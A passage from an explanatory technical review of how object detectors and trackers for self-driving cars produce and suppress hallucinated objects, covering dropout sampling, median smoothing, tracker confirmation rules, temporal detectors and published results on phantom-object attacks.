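Dropout sampling is aimed mainly at unfamiliar objects, such as a drinks shelf that a detector labels a refrigerator. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, ran the detector SSD up to 42 times per image, grouped the boxes and averaged the class probabilities within each group. From the averages qᵢ they computed the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads:

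H = −Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

If one pass gives 0.95 for refrigerator and 0.05 for oven, and the next pass gives the reverse, each pass alone has an entropy of only 0.20. Their average is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. The system rejects groups whose entropy exceeds a threshold, so it can catch passes that are each confident but contradict each other.

Miller and colleagues tested this on 30,000 computer-generated indoor images in which 100 of the 182 object types were unknown to the detector.

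| Method | F1 | False detections on unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, no entropy test | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| One pass, entropy test, threshold for best F1 | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| 10 passes, threshold for the same F1 as one pass | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| 42 passes, threshold for the same F1 as one pass | 0.220 | 9,256 |
| 42 passes, threshold for best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |

At equal F1, ten passes removed 55% of the false detections. An entropy test on a single pass removed 31% without extra passes, so repeated sampling accounts for only part of the benefit. At the threshold with the best F1, 42 passes raised recall from 16.5% to 27.8% but produced 75% more false detections than the ordinary detector. Whether dropout sampling reduces hallucination therefore depends on the threshold. Requiring at least three detections per group reduced the errors only marginally, so most of the benefit came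 from averaging the class probabilities.

SSD is an old detector with a low F1 of 0.22, but newer detectors also make this kind of error. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, tested a version of YOLOv10 trained on driving scenes. They used 1,000 images of objects that resemble its classes and 1,000 images of very different objects or empty backgrounds. None of the images was supposed to contain an object from the detector's classes, but it reported 1,367 such objects with a confidence of at least 0.25.

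He and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which involves a vote. A filter that compares the internal features of each detection with those of familiar objects reduced the count to 734. Further training the model to treat look-alike objects as background, using about 2,000 images of them, reduced it to 218, and both remedies together reduced it to 127. The extra training lowered mean average precision on familiar objects by about one percentage point, and the usual setting for such filters discards 5% of the detections on familiar images. The results may be somewhat optimistic because the team monitored the counts on these same test images while choosing a version of the retrained model.

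He and colleagues did not compare their remedies with sample voting. In principle, retraining has an advantage because it changes what the network treats as an object, while an altered copy can only expose errors that the alteration disturbs. They also report that in a widely used test set of supposedly unfamiliar images, about 13% of the objects that detectors reported were real objects of known classes, which is a reason to distrust some older hallucination counts.

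### What median smoothing guarantees

Voting across noisy copies of an image can provide a mathematical guarantee against small manipulations of that image. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes 2,000 copies of an image with random noise, removes most of the noise with another network and runs the detector on each copy. It sorts the boxes into numbered slots by position and class, then takes the median coordinate of each edge across the copies. A copy with no box for a slot counts as infinity, so a slot yields a box only if about half or more of the copies contain one.

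The median is less sensitive to outliers than the average. If the stray box in the earlier example had replaced the blurred copy's car box in the car's slot, the left edges would be 398, 400, 402, 404 and 700. Their average is 461, well to the right of the car's actual edge, but their median is still 402.

The guarantee covers every manipulation whose size is below a limit ε, where size means the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the median for the manipulated image must lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the unmanipulated one:

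lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues use σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. An attacker who stays within ε cannot make a box appear in a slot that fewer than 7.5% of the noisy copies had filled, or remove one from a slot that more than 92.5% had filled. Each bound holds with 99.999% confidence, because the system estimates the percentiles from a sample.

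The limit is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in this line of research, changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.36 reaches it. A printed patch changes the image far more than that, and Chiang and colleagues leave patch attacks to future work. The guarantee also covers only the stability of detections, not their correctness. If the detector reports a phantom car in nearly all noisy copies of an untouched image, median smoothing preserves the phantom detection as well as it would that of a real car.

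The method also requires 2,000 runs per image, and it lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 48.7% to 31.9% on unmanipulated images. It could guarantee an average precision of 4.2% under attack. An actual attack reduced recall by only 1.1%, so the detector is probably more robust than the guarantee implies, though this was a single type of attack.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Comparing predictions across copies of a frame can also reveal that someone has manipulated it. Many attacks depend on finely tuned pixel changes, which a mild alteration of the image can disrupt while leaving real objects recognisable. In *Weighted Average Precision*, Chai, Lu and Velipasalar reduce the number of colour levels in each frame, run YOLOv3 on both versions and measure how far the two lists of boxes differ in position, size and confidence. Large boxes count for more because harmless alterations mostly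 affect small objects, as Li and Velipasalar (2020) explained in an earlier version of the work, also titled *Weighted Average Precision*. The method reports an attack when the difference exceeds a threshold in three successive frames.

Chai and colleagues report 2.86% false positives and 3.16% false negatives but do not name the setting. Across five attacks on driving videos, 72–73% of decisions were correct for single frames and 91–98% for three frames. The three-frame rule alone is unlikely to explain this jump. If both tests had as many clean as attacked frames and the single-frame threshold was the best available, an accuracy of 72% means that the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most 0.44 at any threshold. In the most favourable case, the check flags every attacked frame and 56% of the clean ones. It would still flag three independent clean frames in a row 0.56³ ≈ 18%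 of the time, for an accuracy of about 91%. The two tests probably contained different mixes of clean and attacked frames.

Even the published false-alarm rate would be a problem in a car. If 2.86% applies to each group of three frames, a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce about 17 false alarms a minute. The five attacks were also general ones that did not take the check into account. Li and Velipasalar argue that their measure may still do better than a simpler one against adaptive attacks, but they do not test this. A false object that is still detected after the colour change produces no disagreement, so the check misses it.

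### Where voting within one image fails

If altering an image leaves the cause of a false detection in place, the detector can repeat the mistake on every altered copy. A mirrored photo of a bicycle without a saddle still has a gap where the saddle belongs, and a brightened photo of a pedestrian on a poster still shows a pedestrian. On Pascal VOC, Casado-García and Heras gained more from combining different detectors than from altering the image, which they attribute to the greater variety of the predictions.

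Crowds make it hard to group the boxes correctly. If two pedestrians' boxes are each 40 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 10 pixels, their IoU is 0.6, which is above the 0.55 that Solovyev and colleagues recommend for fusion. The boxes would merge into one between the two pedestrians, and the list would be missing a real person. Miller and colleagues saw such mergers in cluttered scenes even with a cut-off of 0.8, so they raised it to 0.95. The higher cut-off splits the detections of one object into several groups. In the worked example, the blurred copy's car box would no longer join the others. A strict vote could then reject a real object because its votes are split.

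The choice of grouping method can matter a great deal. Chiang and colleagues raised average precision from 17.6% to 32.0% by changing only how they sorted the boxes into slots. According to *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (2018), earlier work on sampling-based detectors had not examined this choice.

Small objects lose votes more easily. A 10-pixel shift between two 100-pixel boxes leaves an IoU of 0.82, but the same shift between two 20-pixel boxes leaves an IoU of 0.33, which is too low for them to count as the same object. Boschmann and colleagues suspect that a similar matching problem explains why their fusion barely helped with pedestrians. Blurring or shrinking a copy of the image can also erase a small object, and the prediction for that copy then counts as a vote against it.

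Every extra prediction takes computing time. One pass took Miller and colleagues 0.05 seconds, so 42 passes in sequence take 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 66 metres. Newer hardware is faster and can run passes in parallel, and dropout sampling could repeat only the layers after the first random one. *Real-time capable Ensemble Estimation for 2D Object Detection* (Enderich and Heming, 2022) saves time by giving one network several classification heads, final stages that each assign their own class probabilities, and training them to differ. This adds little running time, but the heads all use the same features, so an error in those features can affect every vote.

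## Confirming an object over successive frames

A video camera captures ten to thirty images a second, so a system can compare detections over time without running its detector more often. But the objects and the camera move between frames, so the system must match detections of the same object before it can count them.

### The life of a track

Most systems use tracking by detection, in which a detector processes each frame separately and a tracker links the results. Suppose a tracker is following a car 30 metres ahead, the gap is shrinking by 5 metres per second, and the camera delivers ten frames a second. The tracker predicts that the next frame will show the car at 29.5 metres and sets a gate around that point. If the expected error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres along the road and 0.2 metres across it, an elliptical gate accepts a detection at a distance of dx along and dy across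 when

(dx / 0.5)² + (dy / 0.2)² ≤ 9.2

The limit of 9.2 admits 99% of the car's own detections if the errors follow a normal distribution. A detection 0.6 metres too close and 0.1 metres to the left gives 1.7 and passes, while one that is a metre to the side gives 25 and fails.

When several detections fall within the gates of several tracks, many trackers choose the pairing with the lowest total cost, with at most one detection per track. A Kalman filter then shifts each track's estimated position and speed towards its matched detection. The shift is larger when the prediction was less certain.

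When a detection matches no existing track, the tracker opens a tentative one and normally withholds it from the planner. A single detection usually doesn't reveal the object's speed, so the next gate has to cover every place the object could have reached. For a top speed of 40 metres per second and frames 0.1 seconds apart, the gate must extend 4 metres in each direction. This width makes a chance match with a false alarm more likely.

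When a confirmed track receives no detection, it coasts, which means that the tracker moves it forward according to its motion model, widens its uncertainty and lowers its score (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). This lets the tracker keep the same identity for a car while it passes behind a lorry. The tracker deletes the track after a set number of frames or seconds without a detection.

### Counting detections

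The simplest way to confirm a tentative track is an M-of-N rule. Orguner describes a two-stage version that requires detections in the first two frames and then in at least two of the next three. With an independent false-alarm rate of 0.05 per gate, 95% of tracks opened by false alarms end after one more frame, and only about one in 2,800 passes both stages. A real object with a detection rate of 0.9 passes on 87% of attempts, and when it fails, its next detection opens another track.

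MathWorks' *Introduction to Track Logic* configures the company's tracker to confirm a track after three detections in five updates and to delete it after five misses in six. If the detector finds an object only at updates 1, 3 and 5, the tracker confirms the track at update 5 and deletes it at update 9.

Some detections skip the vote. According to MathWorks' *trackerjpda system object*, a related tracker immediately confirms any track whose detection comes with a known class. This may make sense when most input is unlabelled radar echoes and a class suggests extra evidence. But a camera detector assigns a class to every box it reports, including the hallucinated ones. Passing those classes to the tracker would therefore bypass the vote, even if the confirmation threshold stayed the same.

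Autoware's *radar object tracker*, part of an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, publishes an object only after three measurements. Older documentation for the stack's main tracker, *multi object tracker*, also set three measurements as the threshold for confidence in a bicycle or pedestrian. The current page, *multi_object_tracker*, no longer lists a count, but gives a track lifetime of one second and withholds tentative objects by default. The software now also maintains an existence probability, an estimate of how likely a track is to correspond to a real object. A code change from August 2025, listed by CodeScene, gave this probability a half-life of 0.5 seconds, so a track at 0.95 would drop to about 0.24 after one second of decay.

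### Adding up the evidence

An M-of-N rule gives every detection the same weight, however reliable the sensor is. A sequential score weights each result by how much more likely it is for a real object than for a false track. With a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the natural logarithms of these ratios are

detection: log(0.9 / 0.05) = 2.89

miss: log(0.1 / 0.95) = −2.25

The tracker adds one of these numbers in every frame. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, which is correct if the results are independent. This method is called the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War.

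The test has two thresholds, which follow from the error rates that the engineer is willing to tolerate. If a is the tolerated share of real objects rejected and b is the tolerated share of false tracks confirmed, then

confirm at log((1 − a) / b), delete at log(a / (1 − b))

For a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, the tracker confirms at 6.90 and deletes at −4.60. Between the two it waits for more frames. Starting from 0, two straight detections give a score of 5.78 and three give 8.67, so the fastest confirmation takes three detections. A single miss among them makes it slower:

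| Frame | Result | Score | Existence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | detection | 2.89 | 0.947 |
| 2 | miss | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 3 | detection | 3.53 | 0.972 |
| 4 | detection | 6.42 | 0.998 |
| 5 | detection | 9.31 | 0.9999 |

A 3-of-5 rule would have confirmed this track in frame 4, while the score reaches its threshold in frame 5. The last column comes from converting the score s into an existence probability:

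existence probability = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

A starting score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, so the conversion assumes that half of all new tracks are real. If only one in a hundred is real, the score should start at log(1/99) = −4.60, and a track then needs four detections in a row to reach the same threshold.

In the full version that Orguner gives, a detection also counts for more the closer it is to the predicted position. A detection at the edge of the 99% gate adds 4.6 less to the score than one at the centre, so it can lower the score instead of raising it.

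The score is less suited to deleting old tracks. After 100 straight detections it is 289, and it would take 131 misses to bring it below −4.60. At ten frames a second, a car that had turned off the road would stay on the list for 13 seconds. Orguner lists several remedies: summing only the most recent frames, giving older frames less weight, or deleting the track once its score falls a set amount below its maximum. MathWorks uses the last of these. In its example, each miss lowers the score by 2.30 and the permitted drop is 5, so the tracker deletes the track at the third straight miss.

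Other trackers apply thresholds directly to the existence probability. By default, tracking software from the lidar manufacturer Blickfeld confirms a track at a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. A score of 6.90 corresponds to odds of 990 to 1, but the numbers are comparable only if both trackers estimate the probability equally well.

A small roadside experiment suggests how well existence probability can separate real objects from false ones. The tracker in *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) produced 51 tracks, three of them false. All three came from vegetation while the researchers shook the sensor to imitate wind. Their average existence probability was below 35%, while real objects averaged above 50%. A threshold between the two would have removed all three, but three false tracks are too few to show that the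 gap is reliable. The average over a whole track also can't be calculated until the track has ended, and a car has to decide earlier.

The choice of measure may matter more for deleting tracks than for confirming them. *Histogram-Probabilistic Multi-Hypothesis Tracking with Integrated Target Existence* (2025) compared an existence probability with thresholds on signal strength. Both produced equally few false targets, but the tracker with the existence probability ended tracks considerably faster.

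For camera images, Mendonça, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Seg2Track++*, combined an existence probability with SAM2, a model that follows the outline of an object from frame to frame. The tracker multiplies the odds that an object exists by a factor L:

new odds = old odds · L

If the track has no match, L is below 1 and the odds fall, unless the object appears to be fully hidden, in which case L is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the track has a match, L grows with the confidence score and the overlap between the outlines. It can't fall below 1, so even a match with very low confidence doesn't count as evidence against the object.

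On the training videos of a driving benchmark, this filter alone raised detection accuracy from 79.0 to 79.3 for cars and from 60.9 to 61.5 for pedestrians. On the test videos, the complete system, which also changed the matching in two ways, raised detection accuracy for cars from 71.0 to 73.4. Its accuracy at keeping identities apart fell from 78.2 to 76.5. Mendonça and colleagues attribute this loss to tracks that the filter removed and the system later reopened. They also warn that false tracks can reinforce themselves, because once SAM2 starts to follow a wrong outline, it may keep finding that outline in later frames.

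### A phantom that stays in place

Multiplying the evidence from each frame assumes that false detections occur independently. Motro and Ghosh (2019) give a counterexample in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*. In a driving video from the public KITTI dataset, their lidar detector repeatedly reported a nonexistent vehicle beside the road, with a confidence score of only about 0.15. The cause seems to have been a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles standing close together.

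For a simplified calculation, Motro and Ghosh treat 0.15 as the probability that each detection is real. They also assume that a random false alarm at that exact spot is only 0.01 times as likely as a detection from an object there. After four detections, a standard tracker would arrive at an existence probability of

0.15⁴ / (0.15⁴ + 0.01³) = 0.998

The first term stands for four detections of a real vehicle, and 0.01³ for three more false alarms that happen to hit the same spot as the first. The tracker finds the coincidence so unlikely that it becomes almost certain of a vehicle that the detector doubted every time. (The formula leaves out the 0.85 probability that each detection is false. Including it would raise the result slightly, to 0.999.)

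But the signpost and the poles are still there in the next frame, so they can cause the same false detection again. If they trigger the detector every time, the last three detections would have appeared with or without a vehicle. Those detections then add no information, so the probability should stay at about 0.15.

The score in the worked example has the same problem. If 1% of empty locations trigger the detector in every frame, as in the earlier poster example, an unbroken run of detections can be at most 100 times as likely at a real object as at an empty location, so its score should never exceed log 100 = 4.61. But the tracker's sum passes that value at the second detection and the confirmation threshold of 6.90 at the third, then keeps rising. Raising the threshold would delay confirmation of the phantom by a frame or two, but it would also delay confirmation of every real object.

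### Tracking the suspected phantoms

Motro and Ghosh propose tracking suspected false objects instead of discarding them. Each track carries a probability that it is genuine. When the signpost triggers the detector again, the tracker can match the new detection to the existing track of the suspected false object instead of treating it as an unrelated false alarm. This also makes the tracker less likely to assign the detection to a real car nearby. They consider this protection of real tracks the main benefit.

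The tracker also needs a way to tell the two kinds of object apart. Motro and Ghosh assume that false objects rarely move and rarely persist when the sensor sees them from a different angle. They build this into the probability that an object survives to the next frame. If g is the probability that an existing track is genuine, and the survival probabilities are r₁ for genuine objects and r₂ for false ones, then

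new g = g · r₁ / (g · r₁ + (1 − g) · r₂)

If a car is driving past the object, r₁ might be 0.99 and r₂ 0.70. An initial g of 0.15 then rises to 0.20 if the object is still there one frame later, and to 0.85 if it is still there after ten. If the car is waiting at a traffic light, the viewing angle doesn't change, so a false object is about as likely to persist as a real one, and g should stay near 0.15 however many frames go by. In another KITTI sequence, the detector had low confidence in a real vehicle, but the tracker soon estimated its speed at more than 6 metres per second and raised the probability that it was real.

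Motro and Ghosh tested the method on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles and 8,307 labelled vehicle positions. They measured multi-object tracking accuracy, which subtracts the missed objects, false objects and identity switches, as a share of all real objects, from 100%:

| Detector | Without tracking false objects | With tracking false objects |
|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, a strong lidar detector | 81.4 | 86.6 |
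| VoxelJones, a lightweight lidar detector | 60.6 | 74.7 |
| MonoGRNet, a camera detector, plus sparse lidar | 33.4 | 46.5 |

PointRCNN's gain of 5.2 points corresponds to roughly 430 fewer errors, and VoxelJones's gain of 14.1 points to about 1,170. VoxelJones, the weaker lidar detector, probably gained more because it produced many more false detections. The camera detector alone scored 42.6, so adding lidar made the result worse until the tracker kept a record of non-vehicle objects. Without that record, the tracker often matched lidar echoes from those objects to camera detections.

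The accuracy score combines three types of error, so it can't be used to tell how many of the avoided errors were hallucinated vehicles. Precision improved substantially with PointRCNN, but the improvement was smaller when the tracker was set to report even very uncertain objects. A cautious driving system might use that setting to avoid missing anyone.

The two assumptions about false objects also have exceptions. A poster of a pedestrian on the side of a bus moves with the bus and looks like a pedestrian from many angles. Under this model, its motion would count as evidence that the pedestrian is real.

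Repeated misses have the opposite effect, making the existence probability too low. In one sequence the detector lost a distant black car for three frames. If the car's existence probability started at 0.999 and each miss had an independent probability of 0.05, the standard calculation would reduce the existence probability to 0.11. Motro and Ghosh added a hidden property, "detectable", that can switch off for a while, which makes several misses in a row more plausible. In their example the existence probability then falls only to 0.875. Across the detectors, this addition improved tracking accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points, much less than tracking false objects did.

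When engineers know the cause of a persistent false positive, they can model it directly. *Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2026) models radar signals that bounce off another surface before reaching an object. In one test, on real recordings of three pedestrians and a cyclist between a car radar and a reflective wall, the new tracker located them more accurately and kept their identities more consistently than the other trackers tested. A model of radar reflections would not, however, stop a detector from mistaking a signpost for a car.

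### Parked cars that appear to move

A tracker can also assign false motion to a real object. The detector's box around a parked car shifts slightly from frame to frame, and the tracker may estimate a nonzero speed from this jitter. The system then predicts a path for the parked car and brakes if that path crosses its own, which is another possible cause of phantom braking.

Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp (2026), in *Taming Perception Jitter*, developed a statistical test for this case. Their lidar detector estimates a variance for each position it reports. The test splits a window of recent detections into two halves and compares the average positions μ₁ and μ₂:

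z = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances in each half, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of independent detections. The test computes z separately for two directions and classifies the object as moving if the larger value exceeds a threshold, initially 1.96. Otherwise the system sets the object's speed to zero and uses its average position over the window.

Successive detections of one car tend to share errors, so Schröder and colleagues count each half as a single observation. Suppose each half contains five detections of a parked car with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the averages differ by 0.3 metres. Counting every detection as an observation (n = 5) gives a z of 2.4, and the car appears to move, whereas counting each half as one (n = 1) gives a z of 1.1, and the car counts as static.

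This caution makes slow objects harder to recognise as moving. At ten detections a second, the centres of the two halves are half a second apart. A car moving at 5 metres per second gives a z of 8.8, but a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second gives only 1.8 and would count as static. The system would keep updating the pedestrian's position but would not predict where they are going. Schröder and colleagues did not see moving objects misclassified as static in their test drives. They suggest that moving objects are often in clear view, which makes their estimated variances smaller.

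On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the test did no better than a simple speed threshold. Its average precision for vehicles was 0.94, against 0.95 for the threshold, and both methods reached 0.98 for pedestrians. In drives with the team's own research vehicle, the test substantially reduced false motion and unnecessary stops. Schröder and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Almost every object in nuScenes is either clearly still or clearly moving, while their own recordings contained many objects with a high apparent speed and a large uncertainty, which a speed threshold accepts as moving.

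The road result is less certain than the benchmark result, because the drives had no labels showing which objects were moving. The evidence consists of example scenes, the distribution of speeds and z values, and growing agreement with the safety driver's judgement as detections accumulated. The detector also underestimated its sideways errors on the team's own data, which makes jitter look more like motion, so the threshold needed manual tuning. The test also can't remove a hallucinated object, because a phantom car that stays in one place would count as parked.

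### When a tracker remembers a manipulated frame

Confirmation offers some protection against an injection attack, because a false object has to appear in several frames before the planner reacts. Slow deletion likewise protects against attacks that hide a real object. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined a tracker that, at the settings recommended for 30 frames a second, confirms an object after 6 frames and deletes it after 60 without a match. An attacker would have to hide a car from the detector for 60 frames in a row to reliably make the tracker delete it.

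The same memory can also preserve an error. If a manipulation corrupts the estimated motion of a confirmed track, the tracker can keep moving the track in the wrong direction after the images return to normal. The track is already confirmed, so it doesn't have to pass the test again, and with the recommended settings the false path can last for up to two seconds. The real car may be too far from the old track to be matched to it. The tracker then has to confirm the car as a new object, which takes another 0.2 seconds.

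Jia and colleagues reported that when they manipulated three consecutive frames, the tracker could no longer match the real object to its existing track after the manipulation ended in nearly 100% of attacks. Attacks that only hid the object from the detector succeeded at most about 25% of the time with the same number of frames. The team did not test whether a car would brake or crash as a result.

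They also tried a tracker that confirms after 2 frames and deletes after 5. The attack still needed only two to three frames on average, so faster deletion would shorten the error without preventing it. It would also make the tracker drop real cars sooner when they pass behind a lorry.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on only 20 clips, selected from a random sample of 100. They digitally altered the recorded images and left physical tests to future work. Their tracker matched detections to tracks only by how much their boxes overlapped. They expect the attack to work on trackers that also compare appearance, but did not test this.

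## Detectors that learn from past frames

An M-of-N rule counts detections after the detector has processed each frame. Many newer detectors also take earlier frames as input, and training determines how much influence each frame has. A clear view from half a second ago can help the network recognise a car that is now half hidden. But these detectors have no fixed minimum number of frames that must support a detection. Training rewards the network for matching labelled boxes, so it learns to look for repeated evidence only to the extent that this improves the match.

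### Rescoring boxes across a video

*Seq-NMS for Video Object Detection* (Han, Khorrami et al., 2016) extends non-maximum suppression from one frame to a whole clip. Its method, Seq-NMS, falls between voting and learned methods and needs no training. It links boxes in neighbouring frames if their IoU exceeds 0.5, then finds the chain of linked boxes with the highest total score. It replaces every score in the chain with the chain's average or maximum, deletes boxes that overlap the chain's boxes in the same frames, and repeats with the remaining boxes until none are left.

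Suppose a shadow looks like a car in the third of five frames. Its box scores 0.7 there, and the linked candidate boxes in the other frames score 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. Averaging gives each box 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the false detection. Taking the maximum gives each box 0.7, so one false detection becomes five. If the shadow's box has no links, it keeps its 0.7 under either rule, because the procedure doesn't penalise short chains. A shadow that scores 0.7 in every frame also keeps its score.

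Averaging raised mean average precision from 44.9% to 51.4% on 555 validation clips from the ImageNet video benchmark, and taking the maximum raised it to 50.5%. Han and colleagues also show clips in which Seq-NMS produced many more false positives. They trace this to the search for the highest total, since adding even a weak box to a chain raises the sum. *Feature Flow* (2020) uses the mean of the average and the maximum, which would give the shadow 0.45 in all five frames. Seq-NMS also needs later frames to score the current one, so a moving car could not use it in this form.

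### Stacking scans and remembering objects

A single lidar scan may hit a distant car with only a handful of laser points. To get more points, a detector can shift earlier scans into the self-driving car's current coordinates, mark each point with its age and process all the points together. Qi, Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, using the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains 20-second recordings from self-driving cars at ten scans a second. Average precision for vehicles rose from 74.6% with one scan to 75.3% with two, 76.3% with five and 77.0% with ten.

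Stacking could remove a hallucination if the extra points reveal the object's true shape. For example, a bush may look like the back of a car from one position but not when scans from three positions are combined. If the combined shape still looks like a car, each scan adds more points to the false car. Stacking also corrects only for the movement of the car carrying the sensor, so other moving vehicles appear smeared.

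Storing whole scans soon takes too much memory, so other designs store only information about likely objects. *An LSTM Approach to Temporal 3D Object Detection in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2020) attaches learned features to points that contributed to confident past detections. StreamPETR, a camera detector from *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2023), keeps a queue of selected objects from recent frames, with their positions, speeds and features. In both designs, the stored information can help the network detect a real car that has become hard to see, but it can also lead the network to repeat a hallucinated car that was among the confident detections.

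*MSF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that proposes boxes in the current frame, estimates where each object was in earlier frames and collects the laser points recorded there. If it finds no points, the network may lower the box's score. But a signpost that looks like a car would have left points in every earlier scan, so the history would seem to support the false detection.

*PTT* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) combines the current points with boxes from many past frames. Storing a box takes nine numbers, compared with 512 for 128 laser points with four values each. Mean average precision rose from 74.8% with 4 frames of history to 76.1% with 64, then fell to 76.0% with 128. Because the history consists of a detector's earlier output, a hallucinated object that the detector has reported for several seconds has many boxes in that history.

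*MAD* (Agro and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on that predicts where remembered objects should be now. It raised the average precision of existing lidar and camera detectors by 2.5 to 7.6 points on two driving datasets. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) states that such a memory can recover an object that the current detector misses. The same mechanism could also bring back a phantom that the detector has stopped reporting. Fu and colleagues also warn that when a design relies on a tracker to link past detections, wrong links accumulate and degrade the combined features.

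As with box fusion, these gains in average precision don't show how many hallucinations the past frames removed.

### Using the whole recording

Companies also run detectors on recorded drives to produce training labels without human annotators. The detector can then use future frames as well as past ones, and it doesn't have to run in real time.

Qi and colleagues first run a five-scan detector and link its boxes into tracks. For each track, further networks then use the object's points from the entire recording to refine its boxes. A parked car gets one box for the whole sequence, which removes jitter. Average precision for vehicles reached 84.5%, compared with 74.6% for the single-scan detector. Part of the gain came from sample voting, which merged predictions from ten rotations of the point cloud and added 3.4 points, twice as much as going from one scan to five. The remaining errors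 included false positives on objects shaped like cars, which longer observation doesn't necessarily correct.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Once Detected, Never Lost*, provide the clearest count of errors. Their system extends every track forwards and backwards in time, even where the detector found nothing. This creates many false boxes, so a second network examines the whole track and rescores each one. The test data contained about a million labelled vehicle boxes:

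| Stage | Vehicles missed entirely | High-confidence false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Detector using past and future scans | 21,400 | 13,100 |
| With rescoring of whole tracks | 21,100 | 9,200 |
| With tracks also extended forwards | 9,100 | 8,100 |
| With tracks extended in both directions | 5,100 | 8,100 |

The full system missed 76% fewer vehicles and produced 38% fewer high-confidence false positives, meaning those scored above the level at which a detector finds half the real objects. A stricter vote would have reduced false positives but missed more vehicles. Some of the 5,000 false positives that disappeared were probably badly placed boxes on real vehicles. The share of vehicles with a very accurate box rose from 46% to 57%, and placing a box more accurately can turn a false positive into a correct detection.

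The system took 46 seconds to process 20 seconds of driving, but its need for future frames is the more basic obstacle to using it in a car. Working from recorded frames also lets a system wait for confirmation without losing an object's earliest detections. The labelling system in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) confirms a track after several detections, then backdates it to the first. *DetZero* (2023) keeps the boxes from short tracks in its final labels, which preserves briefly visible objects but can also preserve brief hallucinations. A detector trained on labels that contain hallucinations may learn to repeat them.

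When a sensor is fixed in place, repeated detections in the same spot can be a sign of error. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) studied roadside lidar, where poles, bushes and signposts trigger false detections in almost every frame, while road users come and go. On one dataset, 60% of false "person" detections were in places where the detector had reported a person in at least half of all frames, compared with 19% of true ones. The system multiplies scores in such places by 0.3, so a detection at 0.8 drops to 0.24. This would also lower the score of a correct detection, such as someone waiting at a bus stop where people often stand.

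### Simulated phantoms in the ATLAS benchmark

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested how a detector's learned use of past frames affects its response to deliberate manipulation. They used a simulator to alter lidar data from 195 Waymo drives, alternating 32 clean frames with 32 manipulated ones, or about 3.2 seconds of each. In six versions of the data, a phantom vehicle appears, either at a fixed place on the road or at a fixed position relative to the moving car. In six others, most or all of the laser points from a real vehicle disappear.

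The attack success rate for phantoms is the share of cases in which any reported box overlaps the phantom's box with an IoU of at least 0.7. For hidden vehicles, it is the share in which no reported box overlaps the real vehicle's box that closely. The table covers the two hardest phantom settings and the removal setting with the widest area. The clean score is mean average precision on unaltered data.

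| Detector | Frames used | Clean score | Phantom moving with the car | Phantom at a fixed place | Real vehicle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 10% | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 23% | 33% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 20% | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 28% | 37% | 71% |
| LoGoNet (lidar and camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 12% | 37% | 68% |
| CenterPoint, four frames | 4 | 69.1 | 29% | 45% | 59% |
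| MSF, four frames | 4 | 74.7 | 35% | 46% | 53% |
| MSF, eight frames | 8 | 74.4 | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 35% | 50% | 50% |

All four detectors that use past frames accepted the fixed phantom more often than any single-frame detector did, but they also missed fewer real vehicles. Past frames hardly helped, however, when the simulation deleted every point from the target vehicle. The four-frame CenterPoint failed in 94% of those cases, and the other eight detectors each failed in at least 99%.

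Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors that score higher on clean data resist removal better but accept more phantoms. The number of frames seems to affect phantom acceptance more than the clean score does. DSVT, which uses one frame, scores almost as high on clean data as the eight-frame MSF but accepted the fixed phantom 17 percentage points less often. Doubling MSF's history from four frames to eight raised acceptance from 46% to 54%, while its clean score fell slightly. The evidence is thin because the four temporal detectors are closely related. MSF and PTT both start from boxes proposed by the four-frame CenterPoint.

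The definition of success may also explain part of the pattern. A detector that places boxes more accurately will reach an IoU of 0.7 more often, both on phantoms and on partly erased real vehicles. It would therefore seem easier to fool with phantoms and harder to blind, even if it noticed the same objects as a less accurate detector. Results at a lower IoU would help show how much of the pattern comes from box accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues don't report any.

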